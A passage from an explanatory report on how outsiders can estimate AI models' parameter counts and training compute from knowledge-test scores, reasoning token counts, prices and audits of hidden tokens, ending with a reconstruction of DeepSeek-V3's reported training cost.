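The small SimpleQA gain is weak evidence that the test resists RL, because a model of that size knows few SimpleQA answers to begin with. In relative terms, the two gains are nearly the same, about 17%. If the proportion held for a model that starts at 40%, the same training would add about 7 points. Ma and Hewitt did not test a model that large, so the effect of this kind of RL on a frontier model's knowledge score is still unknown. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes a stricter experiment that applies RL to factual questions without letting the model write any reasoning first, so any gain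 should come mainly from better recall.

Ma and Hewitt also found that, by default, models don't reason about facts as well as they can. Telling them to think step by step raised factual recall by an average of 0.8 points across four models, though three of the four got worse at mathematics. Switching reasoning off lowered recall by 6.9 points, so the choice of prompt matters less than whether reasoning is on.

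### Refusals and post-training

Refusal lowers the estimate more reliably than RL raises it, because the scoring counts "I don't know" as not knowing the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% without thinking, and the later Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%. Li's formula converts these scores to 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters. On the fifth tier, Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions and 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. Li thinks Sonnet 4 probably knows at least as much as 3.7 Sonnet, but no outsider can confirm that. The non-thinking estimates for Anthropic's larger Opus models also fall, from 1.3 trillion for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, as refusals become more common.

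The researcher questions probably make this worse because they include an instruction to say so if the model doesn't know the person, which encourages a cautious model to refuse. A tester could ask for a best guess instead, although a developer can train a model to refuse even then. The penalty for wrong answers also helps somewhat, because it lowers the scores of models that bluff and so narrows their lead over cautious ones.

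Other kinds of post-training can make the size estimates even less accurate. Hermes 3 and Hermes 4 are versions of a 405-billion-parameter Llama model with different post-training, and their scores imply 22 and 58 billion parameters. A model by the company Nex-AGI, built on the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3.1, was estimated at 8 billion, too low by a factor of more than 80.

Before fitting the line, Li removed open models that refuse to an extreme degree or that post-training had visibly degraded. This is reasonable for calibration, but it means that the 3.2-fold interval applies to models without these problems. A tester can't check whether a closed model is an outlier, because its true size isn't available. The broader set of 100 models in Li's analysis of release dates, which probably includes some of the removed models, fits a straight line less closely (82% of the variation explained,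 against 91%).

For these reasons Li describes the estimates for models that refuse many questions as lower bounds. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) also gives lower bounds, but bases them on how well a model has memorised fragments of well-known texts. It combines the results into a single index and uses open models to convert the index to a parameter count. A second procedure determines only which of two models is larger. If a model scored low on both memorised passages and obscure facts, refusals or gaps in its training text would be a less likely explanation for either score.

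### Shared mistakes as evidence of a shared base

Wrong answers can help identify which base model a reasoning model came from, which Epoch AI had to guess in the earlier comparisons. Two models trained separately almost never invent the same wrong founding year for the same museum. Li took the rare facts that both models of a pair got wrong and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer. For pairs from different companies, the median was zero. For versions that appear to share weights, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, it was between 30% and 55%. DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 gave the same wrong answer for 23% of the facts they both got wrong, which Li takes as a sign of further training on a common base.

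The evidence for any single pair is weak because the comparisons often rest on a few dozen shared errors or fewer. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 gave the same wrong answer on 8 of 21 questions, although nobody suggests that they share weights. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 matched several unrelated models, perhaps because Baidu trained it on text generated by other models.

The scores are weaker evidence of whether o3 started from GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. On the knowledge test, GPT-4o scored 65.4%, GPT-4.1 scored 77.2% and o3 scored 76.9%. The closeness of the last two scores favours GPT-4.1 as the base. Reasoning could instead have raised GPT-4o's score by 11.5 points, but few of Li's 30 pairs gained that much.

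### From parameters to training compute

The usual estimate of pretraining compute is 6 × active parameters × training tokens, and a knowledge score measures neither quantity directly. Among the mixture-of-experts models in Li's data, total parameter count explained 67% of the variation in scores and active count explained 41%. This makes sense if all the experts store facts, including those the router leaves idle for a given token. Critics of the first version pointed out that the active counts fell in a narrow range, which lowers the second percentage, and that the typical error was only slightly worse with active parameters. Total parameters therefore seem to be the better predictor, but the margin is uncertain.

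A dense model and a mixture of experts with the same total can therefore have nearly the same knowledge score and very different training compute. Take two hypothetical models with 671 billion parameters, each trained on 10 trillion tokens. The first is dense:

6 × 6.71 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ ≈ 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The second has DeepSeek-V3's proportions, with 37 billion active parameters:

6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹³ ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

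The dense model takes 18 times as much compute. The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP lies between the two models' totals, so no one could tell from the knowledge score alone which side of the threshold a developer was on. But DeepSeek published the number of training tokens for DeepSeek-V3, so an outsider can calculate its training compute.

For a closed model, the tester has to assume both the share of parameters that are active and the number of training tokens. Among the open mixture-of-experts models that Li tested, the active share ranges from about 3% for Moonshot's Kimi K2 (32 billion of 1 trillion parameters) to about 28% for Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B (39 billion of 141 billion). The number of training tokens also differs by a factor of about six between Olmo 3.1 and Qwen3 32B.

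The errors in these estimates compound. Suppose the size estimate is accurate to within a factor of 3.2, the active share of parameters is between 3% and 28%, and the number of training tokens could vary sixfold. If the three errors are independent and each range covers 90% of cases, the compute estimate is accurate to within a factor of about 6. If the tester doesn't know whether the model is dense, that factor rises to about 10. Epoch AI's old score-based method had a 90% error range of up to a factor of 5 for models without reasoning training. A knowledge test could therefore estimate compute for reasoning models almost as precisely, but only if the tester knows that the model is a mixture of experts and that refusals haven't lowered its score.

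The token count may matter slightly less than this calculation assumes, because a model that sees more text also remembers more of it. For example, Olmo 3.1 and Qwen3 32B scored almost the same on AIME 2024, but on Li's test Olmo scored 41.5% and Qwen 46.6%, giving estimated sizes of 12 and 26 billion parameters. Both estimates are too low, but the test ranks the two models correctly by pretraining compute. Li ran Qwen with thinking on and apparently tested Olmo without it, which could account for a couple of the five points. The models were also trained on different text, and this is only one pair.

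### How a developer could distort the test

It is easier for a developer to make its model look smaller than to make it look larger. Training the model to refuse obscure questions lowers the score with little effect on most users, and many developers already do something similar to reduce false answers. A more thorough method is to keep the facts out of the training text. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on anonymised text. On LAMA, a standard test of factual recall, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 3.9%, while the same architecture trained on ordinary text scored 34.7%. The method is meant to make models rely on documents supplied with the question, but a developer could also use it to hide a model's size. A general-purpose chatbot that could recall almost no facts would be hard to sell, so its developer would more likely rely on refusals.

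Raising the score takes more deliberate effort. The simplest way is to train on the test itself. Li warns that the questions should stay private but also announces the release of the full set, so a tester should assume that developers have it. The answers take up so little storage that even a small model could memorise them all. Li proposes generating new questions about different people and places, which takes a few hours of computing. A developer could respond by training on all of Wikidata, but Li cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in it would take about a trillion parameters, more than a small model has.

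A developer could also secretly connect the model to a search engine. Li thinks no company did so during the tests, because a search engine would have found most of the answers to the hardest tier of questions, and no model answered more than about 28% of that tier. This is evidence only against careless cheating, since a developer could limit the search to questions of medium difficulty. Testers could rule out hidden search by running the weights on their own computers, but a closed developer would have to agree to it.

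Adding experts is harder to object to because it involves no deception about the test. A mixture-of-experts model with a very large number of parameters, few of them active for each token, stores many facts while using little compute per token. A developer that wanted to exaggerate its training compute could build such a model, disclose its true parameter count, and claim far more training tokens than it used. The knowledge score would match the disclosed size, so only evidence about the tokens or the hardware could show that the claim was false.

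The clearest cases of a misstated size are models that score too high on factual recall for the size declared. On Li's line, a model with 30 billion parameters should score about 48%. If a developer declared that size and the model scored 70% on fresh questions, the line would put it at about 760 billion, 25 times the declared figure. The worst overestimate among the large open models in Li's table is a factor of 5.4, for DeepSeek V4 Flash, so ordinary error would be an unlikely explanation. The developer would have to show that the model had used search or had seen the answers, or else correct its parameter count.

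## Reasoning token counts and cost per task

Knowledge tests avoid the effect of reasoning by asking questions on which reasoning helps little. On mathematics, science or code, a tester can measure how much a model reasons and adjust for it. Only the developer knows a model's pretraining compute, RL compute and algorithmic efficiency, but every answer from a deployed model gives some evidence of the compute used to produce it.

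### What a user can observe

The usage record that comes with each answer counts the hidden reasoning separately. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, print one from OpenAI's o4-mini for a short problem about a ship, with 130 tokens for the prompt, 2,624 for reasoning and 326 for the answer. A user also knows the effort setting, the price per million tokens and how long the answer took. The cost of the task follows from the counts and prices:

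cost per task = input tokens × input price + (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) × output price.

Reasoning tokens usually account for most of this sum. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, analysed 151 test runs on seven benchmarks, using token counts from the testing company Artificial Analysis and from some runs of their own. In the median run with reasoning on, reasoning tokens made up 94.7% of the cost. For GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond, the share was 76.7% at the "high" effort setting and 85.5% at "xhigh".

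A token count is only a rough measure of compute. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with 17 billion active parameters uses as much compute on 10,000 tokens as one with 170 billion uses on 1,000. Companies also split text into tokens differently, and *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) notes that the same text gives different counts for Claude and GPT models. This difference in counting matters less here, because Ord found a gain of 30 points on AIME per tenfold increase in answer-time compute, and at that rate a 20% difference is worth about 2 points.

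### Curves of score against tokens

A tester can distinguish a stronger model from one that reasons longer by running each model at several effort settings and plotting its score against the average number of tokens per question. With tokens on a logarithmic scale, a reasoning model's points often lie close to a straight line until the score levels off. Longer reasoning moves a model up its own line, so the stronger model is the one with the higher line.

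Ord drew this plot for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its likely predecessor, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using Epoch AI's results on an AIME-style test. The older model scored only slightly below the newer model's line, so reasoning training added little at a fixed answer length. Most of the improvement came from answers about 30 times longer, which the training had taught the model to use productively. This fits Epoch AI's token counts, which imply that Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking produced 20 to 60 times more output than the older model. At 30 points per tenfold increase, 30 times more tokens add about 44 points.

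A tester can use the slope t of a model's own curve to estimate its score at a common token budget B, when it actually used T tokens per question:

score at budget B = score − t × log₁₀(T / B).

Suppose a reasoning model scores 80% with 20,000 tokens per question, and an ordinary reference model scores 45% with 1,000. If the reasoning model gains 30 points with each tenfold increase in tokens, it would score about 41% with 1,000 tokens. Ord's rates imply a gain of about 45 points per tenfold increase in pretraining compute. The reasoning model's estimated pretraining compute would then be six times the reference model's based on the raw scores, but 0.8 times based on the scores at equal token budgets.

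Comparing models at equal budgets does not remove the effect of RL at a fixed answer length. OpenAI's o3 needed about a third of o1's tokens to reach the same scores, so by the same slope it would lead o1 by about 14 points at an equal budget. That lead would look like the result of twice the pretraining compute, even if both models shared the same base. A twofold error is far smaller than the roughly tenfold gain that Epoch AI measured for early reasoning models, and it is close to the average error of Epoch AI's score-based method for ordinary models. These figures are only as reliable as Ord's slopes, which come mostly from one mathematics competition.

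Enforcing a common token budget by cutting answers off would give misleading results. Laber and colleagues stopped any answer that reached 75,000 tokens and counted it as wrong if the reasoning was unfinished. That limit is generous, but a model trained to reason for 20,000 tokens would fail nearly every hard question at a cut-off of 1,000, however well it could have done when set to answer briefly. It is better to use the developer's effort settings and read the score at the common budget off the curve.

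### Switching reasoning off

Testing with reasoning off is simpler and brings the score closer to those of the ordinary chat models that Epoch AI used for its compute curves, but it does not make the answers equally long. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet uses two to three times more tokens, which corresponds to 9 to 14 points at Ord's slope, or a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.6 to 2.1 times at his rates. Longer answers may therefore account for much of the gain that Epoch AI attributed to reasoning training, which was a factor of about 3.2 if the total was tenfold.

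Wani and colleagues found no non-reasoning version of Google's Gemini models to test. They caution that the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of other closed models may differ in more than reasoning. Non-reasoning versions don't always produce fewer tokens. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, the non-reasoning version of xAI's Grok 4.20 produced 870,000 output tokens, compared with 48,000 for the reasoning version. Wani and colleagues suspected a fault such as an endless loop and left the pair out of their averages. Switching reasoning off can also make a model look weaker than it is, as it did for DeepSeek V4 Pro on questions about obscure facts.

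At the other end of the range, the effort setting matters surprisingly little. Wani and colleagues list the change in scores between two settings and an efficiency figure, which is that change divided by the factor by which tokens grew. Dividing the change by the efficiency figure gives the factor for token growth. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, and Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard expert questions.

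| Model | Benchmark | Effort setting | Growth in tokens | Score change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPQA Diamond | high → xhigh | 1.7 times | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | AIME 2025 | medium → xhigh | 2.3 times | +2.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | MMLU-Pro | medium → xhigh | 5.9 times | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | LiveCodeBench | medium → xhigh | 3.3 times | −0.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPQA Diamond | high → max | 2.7 times | −1.7 |
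| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | high → max | 1.6 times | +2.4 |

On AIME 2025, GPT-5.2 gained only 6 or 7 points per tenfold increase in tokens, far below Ord's 30. Using 30 to correct its score down from the highest setting would subtract too much, so the slope has to be measured over the range of token counts being corrected. Two models whose scores have both levelled off need no token correction, but strong models often level off near the top of a benchmark, where scores are a weak indicator of compute.

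### Answer length and model size

If larger models solved the same problem in fewer tokens, the length of an answer would be a clue to a model's size. Laber and colleagues tested this in September 2026 on five of the six models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The models added lists of numbers, checked whether brackets matched, judged whether a string had an even number of ones, and found an item at a given position in a list. For each task and problem size, the team generated 100 problems and recorded the length of every correct answer.

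Larger models solved longer problems, but their correct answers were not systematically shorter. On the list-position task, answer length grew roughly as the square root of problem size for every model, so doubling the list made answers 1.4 to 1.5 times as long. Answer length scaled as model size to the power −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.32 to 0.25. Across the range from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, the largest model's answers could therefore be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.6 times as long as the smallest model's, so the data rule out only a large reduction in length. On the bracket task, larger models wrote slightly more at two of the three randomness settings, and on the even-or-odd task they may have written slightly less.

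Laber and colleagues suggest that a problem may need a certain number of steps regardless of model size. They also note that current post-training methods reward answers for being correct, not for being short. All five models learned to reason from the same teacher, so they may reason in similar ways, and the four tasks are much simpler than GPQA or AIME. Within those limits, the number of tokens in a correct answer is a poor indicator of a model's size, and the difficulty of the problems it can solve is a better one.

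### Price and cost per task

Cost per task seems to account for differences in model size, since a larger model costs more to run, but outsiders see only the price, which includes the provider's margin. Wani and colleagues compared cost and price for six open models. They ran each model on a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, divided the server's cost per second by the number of tokens it generated per second, and compared the result with the price on commercial services in late May 2026. The model names give the total and active parameter counts, so "397B-A17B" means that 17 billion of 397 billion parameters are active.

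| Model | Active parameters (billions) | Cost to run, per million tokens | Commercial price, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 4 | $0.067 | $0.30 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 17 | $0.142 | $3.60 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 22 | $0.162 | $2.15 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 | $0.181 | $3.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 | $0.192 | $0.37 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | $0.196 | $0.52 |

Ranking the models by running cost gives the same order as ranking them by active parameters. This is useful because active parameters, unlike total parameters, enter the formula for pretraining compute. Running cost roughly tripled when active parameters increased eightfold, so it grew approximately with their square root. Estimating active parameters from cost therefore squares the error factor, so a cost estimate that is off by a factor of two gives a parameter estimate that is off by a factor of about four.

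The prices don't follow that order. The service charged the same for a model with 397 billion parameters as for one with 27 billion, and seven times as much for the 27-billion model as for an older one with 32 billion. If the company isn't selling at a loss, a price sets an upper limit on running cost, but the actual cost can be far lower. The price of Qwen3.5-397B was 25 times its running cost. If its running cost had equaled its price, the square-root pattern would suggest a model with several hundred times as many active parameters. Wani and colleagues work for Lenovo, which sells servers, and they calculated costs for a machine that is always busy. Lower use would raise all six costs without necessarily changing their order.

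Prices also distort cost per task on benchmarks. According to *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, reported that one run of OpenAI's o3 used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. That is about $600 per million tokens, roughly 170 times the price of Qwen3.5-397B, so comparing the two models by cost per task would mostly reflect what the companies charged. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) avoids this by pricing every model's tokens at the same rates, $0.195 per million input tokens and $1.56 per million generated tokens. The cost then depends only on the number of tokens, which makes comparisons fairer but removes anything the price could have indicated about model size.

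Agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools, re-read their earlier work at every step. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) measured this for coding tasks with Moonshot's Kimi K3. Text the model had already processed made up 90 to 94% of all tokens. The text it generated made up only 2.5 to 3.6% of tokens but at least half of the cost. An agent's total token count therefore mostly measures re-reading, and the generated tokens are the better measure of reasoning.

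The smooth curve of score against tokens may not hold for agents. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared eight models on coding tasks, with four runs per problem. Token use varied widely between runs of the same problem, but using more tokens did not lead to more success. Agents often use more tokens because they are stuck. In the clinical security audits, GPT-4o read about 169,000 tokens per run and failed 39% of its runs, while Claude read about 34,000 and completed every run. A correction based on AIME would wrongly attribute a gain to GPT-4o's extra tokens.

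### The software around the model

An agent's score also depends on its harness, the software that gives it instructions and tools and controls which earlier text it sees at each step. In September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure. Astra had no extra training between the two tests, and the 37-point difference came from the harness and how it let the model use its tokens.

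The harness also affects cost. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reviews earlier measurements. In one, the cost of a finished software feature varied about 2.5-fold between harnesses with the same model, feature and review standard. In another, removing 38% of the text returned by tools raised the cost by 7%, because the agent took extra steps to recover the missing information.

The wording of a task can matter more than the effort setting. Given only the original bug report, Kimi K3 solved one of the coding problems 47% of the time at low effort and 99% of the time at high or maximum effort. Its average across ten more structured descriptions of the problem was 99.6%. A tester who used only the bug report at low effort could conclude that Kimi K3 was a much weaker model.

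A tester estimating compute should run the target model in the same harness as the reference models, even if the target would do better with its developer's own software. The resulting score may understate the best performance of a model trained for a particular harness, which is a problem for anyone who wants to know what the model can do. But a score raised by special software would make the compute estimate too high.

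### Checking hidden token counts

These corrections depend on token counts that the provider reports and the user usually can't check. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show at most a summary of the reasoning, and the length of a summary does not reveal the length of the original. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *IMMACULATE* that a false count leaves no sign in the answer.

Most research on misreported token counts concerns overbilling, in which a provider reports too many tokens. A developer that wanted to exaggerate its pretraining compute would have a reason to report too few, since a high score with little reasoning suggests a strong base model. But reporting a tenth of the real count would cut the revenue from those tokens by 90%, unless the developer raised its price per token to match.

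Response time offers a partial check on reported token counts. If a model generates 100 tokens a second, 2,624 reasoning tokens take about 26 seconds, so a reported count of 262 would look suspiciously low. However, a busy server could cause the same delay. A provider could also hide extra work by generating several attempts at once and returning the best, which adds computation but little waiting time. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues call this parallel scaling. Timing can also provide clues about a model's architecture. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) fits a relation between response time, network width and number of layers, then uses it to estimate the depth and parameter count of an unknown model. The last step assumes a dense network, so it does not apply directly to a mixture of experts.

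Wang and colleagues' method, PALACE, estimates the number of hidden reasoning tokens from only the question and the visible answer. They trained small models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, on reasoning written by DeepSeek's open models, for which the true length is known. The two trained models based on Alibaba's Qwen came within 33% of the true count for about 88% of general questions, but for only about 63% of mathematics questions and 58 to 60% of coding questions. A simple network given only the lengths of the question and answer came that close for 27% of mathematics questions. Errors partly cancelled over a whole test set, and the two Qwen-based models' totals were off by 5 to 8% for general, mathematics and coding questions and by 14 to 17% for medical ones.

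That is accurate enough for a compute estimate. At Ord's slope, a 33% error in the token count shifts the expected AIME score by less than 4 points and the estimate of pretraining compute by a factor of about 1.2. The weakness is in the training data, because Wang and colleagues require each provider to release examples with the full reasoning and assume these are genuine. They tested the method on models whose reasoning is public, so its accuracy on closed models is unknown.

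Visible text can be miscounted too, because a model can write the same words with different tokens. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "Tangier, Morocco", which a provider could bill as seven tokens when the model had generated four. The paper develops a statistical test that estimates how many tokens the model uses on average for a given text, compares that with the reported counts, and accumulates evidence over many answers.

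Other methods require the provider to commit to its records before anyone audits them. In CoIn, the provider turns each hidden token into a numerical fingerprint and combines the fingerprints into a hash tree, a structure whose single top value changes if any entry changes. The auditor holds the top value, requests a random sample of fingerprints and checks them against it. A second test uses a small classifier to judge whether the sampled reasoning is related to the answer, which catches filler. Sun and colleagues report detection rates of up to 94.7%, falling to 40.1% when the provider had forged only 10% of the tokens. The method looks for invented tokens, so it would not catch a provider that left real tokens out of the tree, the kind of undercount that would make a base model look stronger.

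The method of Guo, Qu and colleagues checks that an answer came from the promised model. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, a kind of sealed record, and must later prove that it computed randomly chosen answers with that model, apart from small rounding differences. If the provider cheated on 10% of requests and the proof exposed only 1% of the false answers, auditing about 3,000 requests would catch it with 95% probability. The method slowed the system by about 1%. However, it assumes that a provider cheats to save computation or charge customers more. It does not cover a provider that uses extra computation to look better, as a developer with an inflated compute claim might.

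A tester who reaches a model through an intermediary such as OpenRouter has another reason to want such proof, because the intermediary could bill for one model and send the request to a cheaper one. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes TokenProv, a system in which the user's software, the intermediary and the provider sign a record of each call. The provider backs its token count with a cryptographic proof or with evidence from secure hardware. An auditor matches every accepted call to exactly one receipt. With signed receipts, the system ran at 94 to 107% of normal speed across five models, and the auditor rejected all 1,600 fraudulent requests in the team's tests. Like the other commitment schemes, it works only if the provider takes part.

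### RL compute and answer length

Even an accurate token count is weak evidence of how much RL a developer did. R1-Zero's answers grew longer during RL training, but from o1 to o3, a tenfold increase in RL compute cut the tokens needed for a given score to a third. Long answers can therefore accompany either a little RL or a lot. They can also come from RL done on another model, as in the models that DeepSeek distilled from R1.

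Developers could also shorten reasoning on purpose by rewarding brief answers during RL. If a model learned to do several steps of reasoning in a single token, it would use fewer tokens for the same score. There is some evidence that models can do useful computation without writing it out, since Gemini 2.5 Flash got most of the benefit of reasoning on factual questions from repeated filler text. A network's size limits how much it can compute per token, but nobody outside its developer could tell how close a given model is to that limit.

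A model that matches another's scores with a third of the tokens uses its tokens more efficiently, but a tester can't tell why from the usage records. At Ord's rates, either ten times as much RL or about twice the pretraining compute would explain the saving.

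## The public test of DeepSeek's training cost claims

In January 2025, outsiders publicly tried to check DeepSeek's training figures. They had much more evidence than scores, prices and token counts, because DeepSeek had released the weights of V3 and R1 and had described V3's training run in detail.

### What DeepSeek claimed

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* of December 2024, training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. Nvidia made the H800 to comply with American export controls, giving it the same computing power as the H100 but slower links between chips. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, for a total of $5.576 million. Of this, $5.328 million was for pretraining, $238,000 for teaching the model to handle long documents and $10,000 for post-training. Pretraining took about 54 days on a cluster of 2,048 chips.

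The dollar figure depends on the assumed hourly price of a chip. For the same kind of chip, Denain and Wu assume $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, which would put V3 at $4.2 million to $8.4 million. DeepSeek's figure also covers only the final training run. The company wrote that it had left out earlier research and ablation experiments, which change or remove one part of a design to see how much that part contributes.

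Headlines mostly reported one number, $6 million. The *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) put V3's cost at one-fiftieth that of comparable models, which implies about $280 million for each of them. That ratio is too high for at least Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Amodei had said cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, perhaps four to nine times V3's figure. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares GPU hours instead of dollars. Meta used 30.84 million H100 hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, 11 times as many GPU hours as DeepSeek reported, and got similar or worse results.

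R1's price made the contrast look even larger. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens when OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Ege Erdil, who examined the figures for Epoch AI, attributed most of that gap to OpenAI's profit margin. He guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American companies in software efficiency, so those companies could probably have trained a model like V3 for a similar sum.

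### The case against the figure

The best-known challenge came from SemiAnalysis. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) objected to the conclusion that a $6 million model meant the world had bought too many chips. They compared the figure to quoting one line of a product's bill of materials as its whole cost, because it left out research, staff and hardware purchases. The research included several months of a team's work on a more compact form of attention, one of V3's main innovations.

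SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund it grew out of, shared access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation. These included about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with many H20s, another chip made for China, on order. SemiAnalysis put the cost of the servers at $1.6 billion and of operating them at $944 million. The numbers come from its own model of chip supply, so outsiders can't easily check them.

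A fleet of 20,000 H800s and H100s, all working on one model for 54 days, could have performed about ten times V3's declared compute. DeepSeek also had a possible motive to understate its chips, because the United States restricted their sale to China. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* cites a remark by DeepSeek's chief executive that the company's problem was access to advanced chips, never money.

But Patel and colleagues did not dispute the number of hours. They accepted $6 million as the chip cost of the pretraining run and objected to people using it as the cost of the model. It is also normal for an AI company to own many more chips than a run needs, since it divides them among research, training and customers.

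Patel and colleagues also thought that DeepSeek had trained partly on text from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later said that such text had entered V3-Base's pretraining only through ordinary web pages. Heavy distillation would make DeepSeek's low compute figure easier to believe, because training on a stronger model's text raises scores with little compute.

V3's scores were harder to reconcile with its declared compute. Meta's Llama 3 70B used 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice V3's figure, and scored 38% on GPQA Diamond, while DeepSeek reported 59.1% for V3. At Denain's slope of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, V3's 21-point lead implies about 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 1.8 × 10²⁶ with Llama 3.1 405B as the reference. V3's token count and active parameters give only 3.3 × 10²⁴, so a capability check would have suggested that DeepSeek had hidden at least 98% of its compute.

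Differences in testing don't remove the gap. Epoch AI measured Claude 3.5 Sonnet 10 points below the score Anthropic had reported. If V3's score were also 10 points too high, the comparison with Llama 3.1 405B would still imply 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, eight times the declared amount. V3's later release doesn't account for the gap either. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability fourfold each year, and report that Amodei put the figure at tenfold. Even at the tenfold rate, the five months between Llama 3.1 and V3 would explain only a factor of 2.6.

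### Rebuilding the figure from the weights

Erdil ignored the scores at first and worked from V3's architecture. Anyone can download the model's configuration file, which lists the sizes of its parts. V3 has 58 layers with 256 routed experts each, and every expert consists of three matrices of 2,048 by 7,168 numbers:

58 × 256 × 3 × 2,048 × 7,168 ≈ 654 billion parameters.

The 256 experts that the router chooses from hold nearly all of the 671 billion parameters DeepSeek declared. The router picks 8 of them for each token, so about 20 billion of their parameters are active at a time. The shared experts, attention layers and other parts make up the rest of the 37 billion active parameters. DeepSeek could not have misstated these numbers without someone noticing.

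The usual counting rule then gives the compute:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Erdil compared this with the chips' peak capacity. DeepSeek reported that each trillion tokens took 180,000 H800-hours, or 3.7 days on the whole cluster. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 2.66 million hours, which matches the reported total for pretraining. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, and Erdil put the H800's peak speed in that format at 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. The chips could therefore have performed 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, and the run used about 23% of that capacity.

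The run's utilisation was below the usual 30 to 50%, and Erdil wondered why it had cost so much given the arithmetic it required. At 50% utilisation, it would have taken about 1.2 million GPU-hours and cost $2.4 million.

His explanation was the traffic between chips. In a mixture of experts, a token's data usually has to travel to experts stored on other chips. Each of the 14.8 trillion tokens is a list of 7,168 numbers at two bytes each, and in each of 58 layers it goes to eight experts. That comes to about 10²⁰ bytes. If every chip could read 50 gigabytes a second from the network, delivering this data would take more than 11 days. Sending the results back and running the backward pass multiply this several times, enough to exceed the whole 55-day run. DeepSeek avoided part of the delay by sending data while the chips were calculating. It also had experts on neighbouring chips work on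 the same tokens more often, so more of the traffic used the faster links between those chips.

Other developers' figures offer a further check on the hours. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists what several of them disclosed, including for Apertus 70B, a dense open model trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Dividing compute by chip-hours gives similar results for four models from four organisations:

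| Model | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Chip-hours | FLOP per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.66 million (H800) | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 30.84 million (H100) | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Apertus 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | about 6 million (H200) | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| Olmo 3 32B, first phase | 1.06 × 10²⁴ | 0.98 million (H100) | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |

V3's 8-bit arithmetic should have let its chips do much more arithmetic per hour than those in the other three runs, but slower links and the communication between its experts probably cancelled that advantage. If DeepSeek had used ten times the hours it reported on the same tokens, its chips would have run at about 2% of their peak speed and done about a tenth as much arithmetic per hour as the chips in the other runs.

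The token count is the weakest part of the check because the released weights don't record it directly. DeepSeek could have understated both tokens and hours by the same factor, and the ratio would still look normal. But a large understatement would imply an implausible amount of text. DeepSeek would have needed 45 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP with 37 billion active parameters, and more than 800 trillion to reach 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the minimum inferred from the benchmark scores. By the counting rule, Llama 3.1 405B used about 16 trillion tokens, close to DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion. An understatement by a factor of two is possible, but one of ten is very unlikely.

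*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reaches the same result from general formulas for training cost. The formulas predict 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours for V3, compared with the 2.8 million GPU-hours DeepSeek reported. The predicted cost is only $2.9 million because the formulas assume a lower price for computation. This check also starts from V3's published design, so it confirms that the reported numbers are consistent with each other but can't show whether DeepSeek reported the true token count.

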